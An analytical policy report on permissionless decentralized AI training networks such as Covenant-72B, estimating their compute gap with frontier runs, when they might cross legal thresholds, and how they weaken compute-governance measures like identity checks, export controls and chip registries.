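Stopping a run halfway does not necessarily remove the model. Covenant AI published the first checkpoint during training, and every active peer had a complete, up-to-date copy. Anyone with enough GPUs could have continued training from there.

Cutting off payments is a second way to stop a run. At about $50 an hour for eight B200s, renting hardware for the 24 or so active peers would have cost roughly $29,000 a day. Few peers would have stayed for long without pay. Bittensor's keyholders could have changed the rules for paying them, and exchanges could have made it harder to sell the tokens for dollars.

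A network that pays providers in its own token can also lose them without anyone ordering it, if investors panic and the token's price collapses. Templar's token fell by 63 percent after Covenant-72B was finished. If it had fallen during the run, a peer earning just enough to cover its costs of $50 an hour would have received tokens worth about $18.50 an hour.

Hugging Face, the website that hosts the finished Covenant-72B model, could delete its own copy but not those that people have already downloaded. Covenant AI has no legal means of recalling the model, because it released it under the Apache License, which permanently allows anyone to use and modify it. In 16-bit format, the model's weights take up about 145 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Compressed to 4 bits each, they take up about 36 gigabytes and fit in the memory of two 24-gigabyte gaming cards.

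Nobody can recall a published model, such as Meta's Llama 2, whether or not its training was decentralized or involved a blockchain. A network of the kind Long proposes might be easier to shut down than a published model, because nobody could keep a private copy and the model would need a functioning network to run.

### What a run without operators would need

A training run that no person or small group could stop would have to replace each of the parties that Covenant-72B relied on. Peers would need to store the training data themselves and exchange updates directly or through many unrelated storage services. A large group of independent validators would have to agree on which updates to accept, with no single official copy of the model. Participants would also need a way to fix software faults and change the training plan, either through rules set in advance or through votes that no small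 group could control.

Parts of such a system exist, but Long found in 2024 that no existing system combined all the technical features needed: working over ordinary internet connections, splitting a large model between different kinds of machine, letting participants come and go, and withstanding sabotage. One of the strongest mathematical results Long cites covers runs in which up to about 9 percent of participants are malicious, which means only one saboteur among 20 contributors. The result also does not extend to models split between machines, and people with little hardware would have to split a large model to train it.

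The run would still need money, so its token would have to keep its value for months under rules that no keyholder could change. Providers would also need enough buyers for the token outside the large exchanges to cover their bills.

Finally, the machines would have to be hard to find or too numerous to shut down. Covenant-72B was trained on a couple of hundred data-center GPUs, which were neither. Home computers would be harder to trace, but Pluralis's training run on consumer-grade GPUs used far less computation, and it too had a company in charge.

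## How far the networks are from frontier training

Covenant-72B, the largest permissionless training run with a detailed public record, took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest run that outsiders have been able to estimate is xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. Epoch AI's estimate is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 1,000 times as much. The largest frontier runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so Covenant-72B is about the size of a frontier run from four years before Grok 4.

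Runs on consumer hardware are further behind. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis trained its model with 8.6 billion weights for 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer GPUs. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, yet the model ended up almost as good as one trained on an ordinary cluster. This is good evidence that the method can cope with unreliable machines. But the run used about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, some 19,000 times less than Grok 4, and Pluralis supplied most of the computing itself.

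A small organization can do more with an ordinary data center. In August 2026 Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University, started training a model on about 800 of Nvidia's data-center GPUs. 虎嗅网's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the planned training compute at 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than five times that of Covenant-72B. Two weeks in, Hall reported in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) that training was going "almost boringly well".

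### Top speed and achieved speed

The networks look closer to frontier training in Epoch AI's comparison of speeds than in its comparison of sizes. In December 2025 Epoch AI put Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta at 3 × 10²⁰, about 300 times as fast. But the batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues report imply that Templar achieved only about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

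The likely explanation is that Epoch AI used the top speed of Templar's chips. An average of 24.4 peers with eight B200s each makes about 195 GPUs. Nvidia rates a B200 at about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and half that with 16-bit numbers. If Covenant-72B's main training used 16-bit numbers, as its later fine-tuning did, the two speeds fit together:

| What the figure counts | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
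| All 195 GPUs at top 8-bit speed | 8.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| The same GPUs at top 16-bit speed | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Only the 16.9 peers whose updates the run used | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| The 23 percent of top speed that those peers achieved | 7 × 10¹⁶ |

Epoch AI calls its Templar figure "effective throughput", but it had already cut the data center's speed to 30 percent of the maximum. The gap is about 4,300 times when achieved speed is used for both. It would be about 2,600 times for another of the largest sites, which Epoch AI counts as having 300,000 H100-equivalents.

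Data centers have grown since then, and the largest is now Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. If Colossus 2 is at least as fast as the Atlanta site was, even Huawei's site could train about 300 times as fast as Templar did.

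The networks are behind frontier training mainly because they have far fewer chips, rather than because their connections are slow. Covenant-72B achieved about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per GPU, counting the peers whose updates went unused. That is about 80 percent of the 4.4 × 10¹⁴ implied by Marin's plan for training in a data center. The comparison somewhat favors Covenant-72B, because Marin's type of model is harder to run efficiently, but the difference in chip count is much larger. Covenant-72B's network has a couple of hundred chips, while the largest data centers have hundreds of thousands.

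### What a frontier run would cost

The computing used to train Covenant-72B cost about $2.7 million at rental prices, including computing by peers whose updates went unused. A training run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $2.8 billion at the same price per operation.

Data centers can be cheaper than the network. H100s rented at $2.35 an hour and running at 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed could have done Covenant-72B's computation for about $800,000. Many data-center runs fall short of 40 percent, so the network's cost disadvantage is probably smaller than this suggests. But there is no sign of the large savings that supporters expect from idle hardware, because Covenant-72B's peers used the same expensive GPUs as everyone else.

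### When the trends would meet

Epoch AI found that the size of decentralized runs had grown about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. The gap therefore shrinks by a factor of four each year:

years to catch up = log(gap) ÷ log(network growth ÷ frontier growth)

= log(1,000) ÷ log(20 ÷ 5) ≈ 5 years

Epoch AI estimates that the networks would take five and a half years to catch up with frontier training, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold. Catching up from the 4,300-fold gap in speed would take six years.

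The twentyfold rate is doubtful. Epoch AI bases it on a 600,000-fold increase since 2020, but over five years that is about fourteenfold a year. At that rate, closing a 1,000-fold gap would take almost seven years. Epoch AI may have fitted a trend line through all the runs instead of comparing the first with the last.

Recent growth has been slower still. Covenant-72B, from March 2026, used eight times as much training compute as INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect described in December 2024. That is about fivefold growth a year, no faster than the frontier, and at that rate the networks would never catch up. No permissionless run since Covenant-72B is known to have used more compute. If growth had continued at twentyfold a year, a run of about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have appeared by now. Records tend to come in jumps, so nine months without one doesn't prove that growth has stopped.

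In June, TAO Daily's *Bittensor Is About To Break Its Own AI Record Again* reported that the founder of Chutes, a Bittensor subnet, had started training a larger model, with 176 billion weights, "for fun". The run was about 140 steps in, and the plan was to train on perhaps more than a trillion tokens. If the model used all its weights for every token, a trillion tokens would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice as much as Covenant-72B took. There is no sign that the run finished.

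The trillion-weight run that BlockEden.xyz expected in May would have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule of thumb. Templar would have needed more than 50 years to do that much computation at the speed it achieved for Covenant-72B.

The frontier may have slowed too. Grok 4's training run was still the largest known a year after the model's release, although companies now keep most figures secret. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large run, which the company has delayed until January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That would be about 3,100 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

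### How much hardware a network could attract

Whether rapid growth can resume depends on how many machines strangers will contribute. Folding@home, Bitcoin and Pearl have all attracted far more hardware than any joint training run, but their work is much easier to divide among machines.

Folding@home peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2020, when volunteers joined to help study the coronavirus. Epoch AI calculates that a network that fast could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly what was used to train GPT-4. This assumes that training would run as fast as the protein simulations. At 30 percent of that speed, the total would be about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

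Folding@home's volunteers also worked on separate simulations, so they rarely had to exchange data. Training separate copies of a model takes extra computation to reach the same quality, and this penalty grew as the number of machines rose to eight. If it kept growing as it did over that range, 280,000 machines, roughly the number of GPUs Folding@home had, would need about 11 times as much computation as a data center to produce an equally good model. That is a very long extrapolation, but even a much smaller penalty would use up most of the computation the volunteers supplied.

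Bitcoin is a better guide to how much money a token can attract. Epoch AI values Bitcoin miners' equipment at about $30 billion, multiplying the network's hash rate by the cost of new capacity reported by one mining company, IREN. The same money would buy an AI data center of about one gigawatt, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The mining machines would be useless for training, because their chips can only solve Bitcoin's puzzles. By IREN's figures, they account for about 63 percent of the cost. The other 37 percent, about $11 billion, is for buildings and power supply, which owners could reuse for AI if they bought new chips. But a company with that much money and electricity could simply build its own data center.

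Pearl, the cryptocurrency that pays for matrix multiplication, comes closest because its miners use GPUs. Basu puts the network's speed in late May 2026 at 24 × 10¹⁸ mining operations per second and that of an H100 at 500 to 700 × 10¹², so Pearl mined as fast as 34,000 to 48,000 H100s. If mining speed is a fair guide to training speed, that many H100s running at 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed could do 1.4 to 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Over 100 days, they would do 1.2 to 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at least 240 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

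Most of these GPUs were gaming cards. About a quarter of the machines Basu examined seemed to have cards slower than an RTX 3090. Pearl's mining program needs less than 4 gigabytes of memory, and its miners never have to exchange large files. To train a large model, developers would have to split it among thousands of these cards, and so far they have done this only on a small scale.

Pearl's data-center GPUs would be easier to use. Basu classified 289 of the 8,012 machines as at least as fast as an H100. If the rest of the network had the same mix, Pearl had about 5,700 such machines, enough for about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The estimate is rough, since Basu's sample came from one pool's busiest miners and a machine with several gaming cards can look like one with an H100. Still, a token only a few months old may have attracted enough suitable chips for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

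| | Folding@home | Bitcoin | Pearl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible run, on paper | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, after buying new chips | 1.2–1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Can the chips train AI? | The GPUs can | No | Yes |
| Memory | Too little on most machines for a large model | No use for AI | Too little on most machines for a large model |
| Links between machines | Ordinary internet | Ordinary internet | Ordinary internet, faster for those in data centers |
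| Who paid | Volunteers | Mainly buyers of new bitcoins | Buyers of new Pearl coins |

Pearl was paying its miners $1.6 million a day, and at that rate 100 days would cost $160 million. But within ten days in May, the coin's price rose from $0.30 to $1.70 and fell back to $0.61. If the price had stayed low, many miners would probably have left, and a training run would have lost their machines.

Epoch AI concludes from Folding@home and Bitcoin that decentralized runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger and that their rapid growth could last three to six years. The time estimate doesn't follow from the size estimate. At the networks' growth rate of twentyfold a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. Three to six years would be right for fourfold annual growth, which is how fast the gap with frontier training is narrowing.

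The correction makes catching up look even less likely. Five years of twentyfold annual growth would multiply the size of a network's largest run by 3.2 million, to about 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 500 times what Epoch AI thinks Bitcoin's $30 billion could support. Chips will get cheaper, and the frontier may slow down before it reaches that size. But the networks would run out of hardware long before they caught up, unless they attracted far more money than Bitcoin's miners have spent.

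### Why the gap in ability may be smaller

Better methods let developers train a more capable model with the same amount of computation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. According to backslashN, the figure includes reinforcement learning, and many of the models took "considerably less".

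Covenant-72B is at most about 200 times smaller than these models, rather than 1,000 times. Size is also an unreliable guide to ability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

Covenant-72B took about as much computation to train as a frontier model from 2021, but Clark compares its quality to that of models from 2023 or 2024.

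Networks can also use methods that others have published. Marin tested a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, in a run of about 10²³ FLOP. Hall reports that the model trained 3.6 times as fast in practice as Marin's earlier design, which used every weight for every token. Covenant-72B also used every weight for every token, so a similar change might have produced a much better model for the same money.

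The saving is harder to get over the internet. A mixture-of-experts model needs less computation, but peers still have to store all its weights and exchange updates to them. Marin's current model has 535 billion weights, of which 23 billion are active for any one token. Training it with Covenant-72B's methods would take about 8,600 gigabytes of memory per peer, compared with 1,160 for Covenant-72B, and each update would be about 15 gigabytes, compared with 2.

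Some algorithmic improvements also help large runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP and a fourfold gain at 10²⁵. Marin's result suggests that mixture-of-experts already works well at the size of today's decentralized runs. Other methods may not, and the leading companies keep many of theirs secret.

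Companies also spend heavily on experiments to find those methods, and the FLOP count of a finished model doesn't include those experiments. A network without a research budget would have to wait for someone to publish or leak the results.

Nesov's reply gives a rough idea of how much compute a network would need even with the best methods. Suppose Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and methods available later in 2026 are three times as efficient. Training an equally good model would then take 10²⁶ FLOP. These figures are guesses. If a network's training compute grew twentyfold a year from Covenant-72B's level, it would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in less than two years. Matching today's best models is still much easier than catching up with the frontier, because Anthropic would have better models by then.

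### The optimists' case

Brukhman argues that a decentralized network is closing the gap faster than either the United States or China, and that the long-term winner of the AI race may not be a country. Brukhman founded CoinFund, an investment firm that has backed Pluralis and Prime Intellect, so the argument also promotes the firm's own investments. The twentyfold growth rate gives the argument some support, but Brukhman also describes the network as training "frontier-scale models", and no decentralized run has come close to that scale.

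A better argument for optimism is that many chips are outside frontier companies' control. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025, and separately estimates that the five best-funded developers together used less than half of the world's supply. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP with 16-bit numbers needs about 32,000 H100s for three months, or 0.2 percent of the worldwide total. But the chips' owners can already rent them out elsewhere, so a network would have to pay at least the market price.

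Network connections could also support larger runs. Epoch AI calculates that Prime Intellect could have trained a model 16 times as large as INTELLECT-1 over similar connections by compressing updates further and sending them while training continued. Developers usually increase the training text in proportion to the model, so the run would also use 16 times as much text and take 256 times as much computation, or about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Covenant-72B, which was trained with some of these techniques, is seven times as large as INTELLECT-1 but used only about 10 percent more text, so it took about eight times as much computation. If the text had increased in proportion, it would have taken about 50 times as much.

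Epoch AI nevertheless thinks the networks are unlikely to reach frontier levels of computing power this decade, and their slower growth since 2024 strengthens that conclusion. It does expect them to produce larger open models and, as chips and methods improve, not to fall very far behind the frontier. That depends on the networks finding the money for much larger training runs than they have managed so far.

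### When a run might cross the legal thresholds

A network does not have to catch up with the frontier to reach the size at which AI laws apply. Covenant-72B was about 21 times below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for systemic risk and about 208 times below the 10²⁶ FLOP in the California and New York laws. The table gives the dates on which the largest permissionless run would cross each threshold, first if growth had continued from March 2026 and then if it resumes from the same size in December 2026:

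| Growth per year | 10²⁵, from March | 10²⁵, from December | 10²⁶, from March | 10²⁶, from December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twentyfold, Epoch AI's trend | March 2027 | December 2027 | December 2027 | September 2028 |
| Fivefold, the rate since INTELLECT-1 | January 2028 | October 2028 | July 2029 | March 2030 |
| Twofold | July 2030 | April 2031 | November 2033 | August 2034 |

The December dates are more realistic because no larger run has appeared. If the fivefold trend continues, a permissionless run would cross 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2028 and 10²⁶ in early 2030. Epoch AI lists Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶.

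Another way to judge these dates is by the hardware required. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because developers who start later can use better chips and methods. At Covenant-72B's efficiency, a network would need about 150 peers with eight B200s each (1,200 GPUs) to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in nine months, and about 1,500 such peers (12,000 GPUs) to reach 10²⁶.

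At Covenant-72B's cost per operation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $56 million and one of 10²⁶ FLOP about $560 million. Bittensor creates about 1.3 million TAO a year, worth some $330 million at $253 each, the price TAO fell to in April. If miners could sell their usual 41 percent without pushing the price down, they would have about $100 million to spend over nine months. That would pay for the smaller run only if more than half of all miners' income on the network went to it.

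## Which oversight measures the networks weaken

Compute marketplaces weaken identity checks more than any other oversight measure, because some rent chips to customers without asking who they are. The marketplaces have had little effect on the other measures so far, mainly because they are small. Several measures also have weaknesses that would remain if every marketplace closed.

### Reporting duties above a compute threshold

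A duty to report large training runs depends on a developer that the law can identify and that knows how much computation its model took. When strangers train a model together, there may be no identifiable developer, and the participants may not know the total.

Covenant-72B, the largest documented permissionless run, had a developer that European regulators could have identified. Covenant AI named itself as the organizer and published the model's size and its best estimate of the amount of training text. The run used far less compute than the thresholds for the strictest duties, but more than the 10²³ FLOP at which the European Union's basic duties begin.

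Teutonic, the contest that followed on the same subnet, fits these laws less well. Its miners did not have to disclose how they trained, so the organizers could not report a total even if a law required it. Ansari cites a related criticism of thresholds, that nobody has settled what counts as a distinct model when developers keep refining an earlier one.

The laws in California and New York would miss most such projects because their main duties apply only to developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. A network that pays providers in new tokens might fund a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with almost no revenue, a possibility lawmakers may not have considered. Michigan's bill bases its threshold on computing spending, so it would come closer to covering such a network, though somebody would still have to add up the spending.

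### Identity checks by cloud providers

An identity check requires a company between the customer and the chip. Large cloud companies have "Know Your Customer" policies like those of banks, as Shedlock (2024) notes in *China Gains Secret Access To Nvdia Microchips By Renting Computers*, a commentary on a Wall Street Journal investigation.

US law has done little to require cloud companies to check their customers' identities. In 2023 President Biden ordered American cloud companies to verify foreign customers, but the order has since been revoked. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 to keep "foreign malicious actors" off American clouds, according to Quartz's *Nvidia chips are banned in China*. The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China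 AI Loophole* (2026). Ansari classes identity checks as feasible in the near term but not yet ready for use. A single company can check its own customers fairly easily, but the companies would have to coordinate with one another.

Marketplaces differ in how much identification they ask customers for. In 2024 io.net's user guide advertised that, without identity checks, customers could start a cluster in less than 90 seconds. The company now asks customers who pay by card for government identification. Akash does not require a name for an account on its blockchain, and its website promises "No de-platforming".

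Akash asks for more information from people who rent out gaming GPUs from home. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) require them to give a name and email address and to declare that they are not citizens of Iran, North Korea or other places under US sanctions. io.net's checks on customers who pay by card show that a marketplace can verify identities if the company behind it chooses to, and a government could require it to do so.

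Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data. Akash's public ledger already contains most of the information needed for this count. But the count would be of little use unless each account belonged to a known customer.

### Export controls on chips

US export controls work because few companies make advanced chips and sellers need a license to ship them to China. Marketplaces don't make or ship chips, so they don't weaken the controls on chip shipments. But they could let a restricted company use chips abroad that it cannot buy.

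The closest evidence comes from the Journal's 2024 investigation. A broker named Derek Aw put more than 300 servers with H100s in a data center in Brisbane, Australia, and three weeks later a company in Beijing was using them. The Journal described a trade in which contracts on a public ledger identified buyers and sellers only by strings of letters and numbers, and buyers paid in cryptocurrency. Aw said even he might not know a buyer's real identity.

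The Journal reported that io.net did not check identities, but not that a restricted buyer had used it. There appears to be no public case of a restricted buyer renting chips through io.net, Akash or any similar marketplace. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, since anonymous customers are hard to find. Lawyers told the Journal that such rentals broke no law, so investigators also had little reason to look.

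Chinese companies have had larger and simpler sources of chips. If Aw's servers held eight chips each, the usual number, they had about 2,400 H100s in total, almost three times as many as customers of Akash, Render and io.net together pay for. The Shanghai startup INF Tech gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through an Indonesian company, according to 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. If each chip is as fast as a B200, they have the computing power of about 5,200 H100s. Fudzilla's *China taps Nvidia kit through a maze of middlemen* (2025) notes that this arrangement did not appear to break US law either.

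Google and Microsoft have also offered Chinese companies access to Nvidia chips in data centers outside China, as Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips*. Other chips reach China physically. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that smugglers dismantled servers abroad and shipped the chips to China for the AI developer DeepSeek.

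A US rule restricting remote access to advanced chips took effect on November 19, 2026. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule would stop companies from getting around its restrictions through data centers in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It also extends licensing to chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company suspected of selling remote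 access to Chinese firms.

The rule effectively makes identity checks part of export control, because a data center must know who its customers are to tell whether it needs a license. This is awkward for data centers that list spare chips on a marketplace, where they may see only a customer's account number. They may have to ask the marketplace for names or stop listing their chips there. The rule is new, and it is not yet clear which they will do or how regulators will trace customers who hide behind intermediaries.

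Kryś and colleagues expect controls on the chips themselves to remain useful, and suggest that regulators also consider the speed of a chip's memory and of the links inside a server. Even the permissionless runs depended on fast memory and links, since each Covenant-72B peer needed eight data-center GPUs that could work closely together.

### Monitoring of large data centers

Governments can find frontier training partly because it uses so much electricity in so few places. Ansari rates inspections and rough monitoring of power use as ready today. Software that analyzes a cluster's power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. Nor has anyone published how often power monitoring misclassifies other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, as AI training.

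A compute marketplace does not need a large site. In spring 2026, the miners of the cryptocurrency Pearl drew about as much power as a large data center, but there was no single building for an inspector to visit. Basu could still estimate Pearl's size and power use because the network's total speed was public.

A permissionless network is hard to keep secret because strangers need to know how to join it, and regulators can join too. Every peer in Covenant-72B held the whole model, so a government could have rented eight B200s for roughly $110,000 and watched 91 days of training as a peer. It would have learned a great deal about the model, but not who owned the other machines or where they were.

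Covenant-72B's training run would have been hard to detect from its power use even if all the hardware had been in one building. A server with eight B200s draws roughly 14 kilowatts, so the 24 or so active peers, with one such server each, drew about 340 kilowatts. The largest training runs in 2025 used about 300 times as much.

### Chip registries and location checks

A chip registry would give each advanced chip an ID number and track it from the factory until its owner destroys it. Ansari considers such a registry feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories could make the relevant chips in 2023. Renting out a chip changes who uses it but not who owns it or where it is, so marketplaces would not make a registry much less accurate.

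A registry could help investigators even with a run like Covenant-72B, because it would list the owners of the B200s. Investigators would still have to match owners to anonymous accounts, probably with help from data centers and cryptocurrency exchanges. A registry would be less useful for runs on gaming cards, since the proposals cover only the most advanced AI chips, but those runs are still too small for this to matter much today.

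Location checks use the speed of light to limit how far a chip can be from a server at a known place. The server sends the chip a coded question and times the signed reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 3,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen such servers and cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

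A location check could expose a smuggled chip, but it doesn't identify who is using a chip that stays put. Aw's servers would have passed a location check in Brisbane while the company in Beijing was using them. Registries and location checks therefore need to be paired with identity checks on customers, whether they come through a marketplace or a broker.

Progress in training methods has done more to weaken another hardware proposal, which would limit the speed of links to chips outside an approved group so that nobody could combine many small groups into a frontier cluster. One version sets the limit below 1 gigabyte per second, but Covenant-72B's peers trained together over slower connections than that. Ansari cites doubts about the long-term value of such limits and classes those built into chips as speculative.

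### Proposals to pause or pace frontier training

Plans to slow AI development assume that governments can identify the few companies at the frontier and give them orders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause, but in November 2026 he outlined one such plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The proposed law would let the government block risky training and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

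The networks are too far behind for a 90-day wait to matter. Grok 4 used about 1,000 times as much computation as Covenant-72B. If frontier training stopped completely for 90 days while the networks kept growing fivefold a year, the gap would shrink to about 670 times. At twentyfold annual growth, it would still be about 480 times.

A pause of several years would be different:

years to reach Grok 4's size = log(1,000) ÷ log(yearly growth)

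This gives 4.3 years at fivefold growth and 2.3 years at twentyfold. The networks would still have to find the chips and the money. A long pause might help them, because it could leave data-center chips idle and investors looking for something else to fund. To enforce a pause, a government would need to control large amounts of rented computing as well as the leading companies.

When the government can step in also matters. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework from June 2026, says the government should be able to "block or deter the deployment" of models that could cause catastrophic harm. That power works when a company keeps its model on its own servers, but it does little once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, as happened with Covenant-72B. The power to block training, which is in Amodei's November outline, is therefore more useful against an open network,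 provided the government acts before the run publishes a capable checkpoint and the run has an organizer or large hosts it can order to stop.

Some researchers propose chips that would slow down or stop unless a regulator renewed their licenses. Marketplaces would not weaken this control, because it would work the same way on rented chips as on owned ones. But nobody has built a working version. Ansari cites an estimate that such controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Many countries would also object to a foreign government being able to switch off their computers.

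### One developer with machines at many sites

Much of the debate about decentralized training concerns a different threat, a single well-funded developer that spreads its own machines over many sites. This developer does not need to issue a token, recruit participants publicly or guard against strangers who fake their work. It avoids most of the problems that have held back the marketplaces, but it must pay for all the hardware, and its purchases leave records.

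Heim and Pilz, the researchers Transformer interviewed in 2025, had this kind of training in mind when they called the fears overstated. They argued that governments could track the chip purchases of the dozen or so companies that own enough data centers for it, even if those companies spread the chips out. Cloud companies could share information about customers who rent from several of them. Anyone else would need a great deal of money, and the construction would be hard to hide. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives more weight to the possibility of evasion and recommends added safeguards, including chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing.

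The same measures perform differently against the two threats:

| Measure | Strangers' machines on a marketplace | One developer's machines at many sites |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting above a threshold | Weaker if nobody can add up the computation | Depends on the developer's honesty |
| Identity checks | Weak where the network accepts unnamed customers | Little use if the developer owns the machines |
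| Export controls | Still limit the supply of chips, but remote users are harder to identify | Still limit what the developer can buy |
| Monitoring of large sites | Weaker, though the network recruits in public | Weaker, because each site is smaller |
| Chip registry | Identifies the owner but not the user | Identifies the buyer |
| Order to stop training | Must reach an organizer or many owners | Must reach one company |

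Chip tracking therefore works better against the single developer, while identity checks work better against the misuse of marketplaces. A government that watched only large data centers would solve neither problem.

### Where the researchers disagree

Heim and Pilz saw no crisis in 2025, while Ansari warned in 2026 that governments' ability to detect frontier training from its physical footprint "could erode within a decade". The two positions are compatible because Ansari's warning depends on distributed training continuing to scale, whether by large companies or volunteers. Permissionless networks are not currently scaling fast enough to have that effect, since their largest run has grown no faster than frontier training since 2024. Large companies already train across several data centers, so they could make physical detection harder even if every marketplace failed.

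Kryś and colleagues worry that governments could lose the ability to detect training and shut it down, and that scarce hardware could stop limiting who can develop advanced AI. They do not conclude that governments should suppress decentralized AI, and would first ask how much risk it adds to what published models and ordinary clouds already allow. They write that intervention may be unnecessary if the networks stay far behind the frontier and society develops good defenses. They also call for faster work on identity checks and on ways to recognize a training run divided among several clouds.

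Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, rejects the whole approach. In Ansari's summary, Mueller sees AI as nothing more than ordinary computing spread over many machines. Anyone who wanted to regulate something so general would need total control of the world's networked computers, and Mueller considers that unrealistic at best. Ansari calls this the strongest skeptical position in the literature.

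Mueller's objection is weaker against today's thresholds and export controls because they cover only a small part of computing, namely very large training runs and the most advanced chips. But as methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from less computation. A government that wanted to keep up would have to lower its thresholds and watch more people, moving closer to the total control that Mueller describes.

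Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay from late 2024, describes the same dilemma. If a threshold stays fixed while computing gets cheaper, it burdens small companies, and if lawmakers raise it, they miss small models that have become as capable as older large ones. The essay compares attempts to control AI development to the war on drugs, which drove a trade underground. Instead of such controls, it recommends institutions that can cope with widely available AI. That advice does not depend on marketplaces succeeding, and the essay describes training on millions of home computers as unlikely.

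Supporters of decentralized AI also claim benefits that a strict regime could destroy. Kryś and colleagues mention models that many people own together, which could limit the power of a few companies and their home countries. Decentralized training might also use private data, such as conversations or readings from cars, without the owners handing it over, so countries could cooperate on a model while keeping their data at home. Training Covenant-72B did not test the claim about private data, because its organizers chose the training text. The model is better evidence for the claim about spreading power, since anyone can now use and change it, but only people with expensive hardware could help train it.

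### Effects below the frontier

Marketplaces are already large enough for work that needs much less computation than training a frontier model, such as fine-tuning. Ansari cites research that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation of the original training. For a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP, that is at most 10²³ FLOP, which about 32 H100s could do in three months using 16-bit numbers. Any small cloud company could supply that many, so marketplaces only add another source. The research concludes that fine-tuning is too common for regulators to track.

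Reinforcement learning is a harder problem for compute thresholds because it can improve a model greatly with little computation. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 10 to 71 percent on a mathematics competition during reinforcement learning that took about one-fifth as much computation as its earlier training, according to an article by Epoch AI and staff from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. OpenAI's o1 made a similar jump over GPT-4o, probably with less than 10 percent more computation, but outsiders had to guess both that figure and which model o1 started from.

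This kind of training also suits scattered machines, so Transformer expected it to make monitoring harder. But Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2, which Prime Intellect trained this way, did worse than the model it started from. They could not tell whether this was because the machines were scattered or because of some other flaw in the method.

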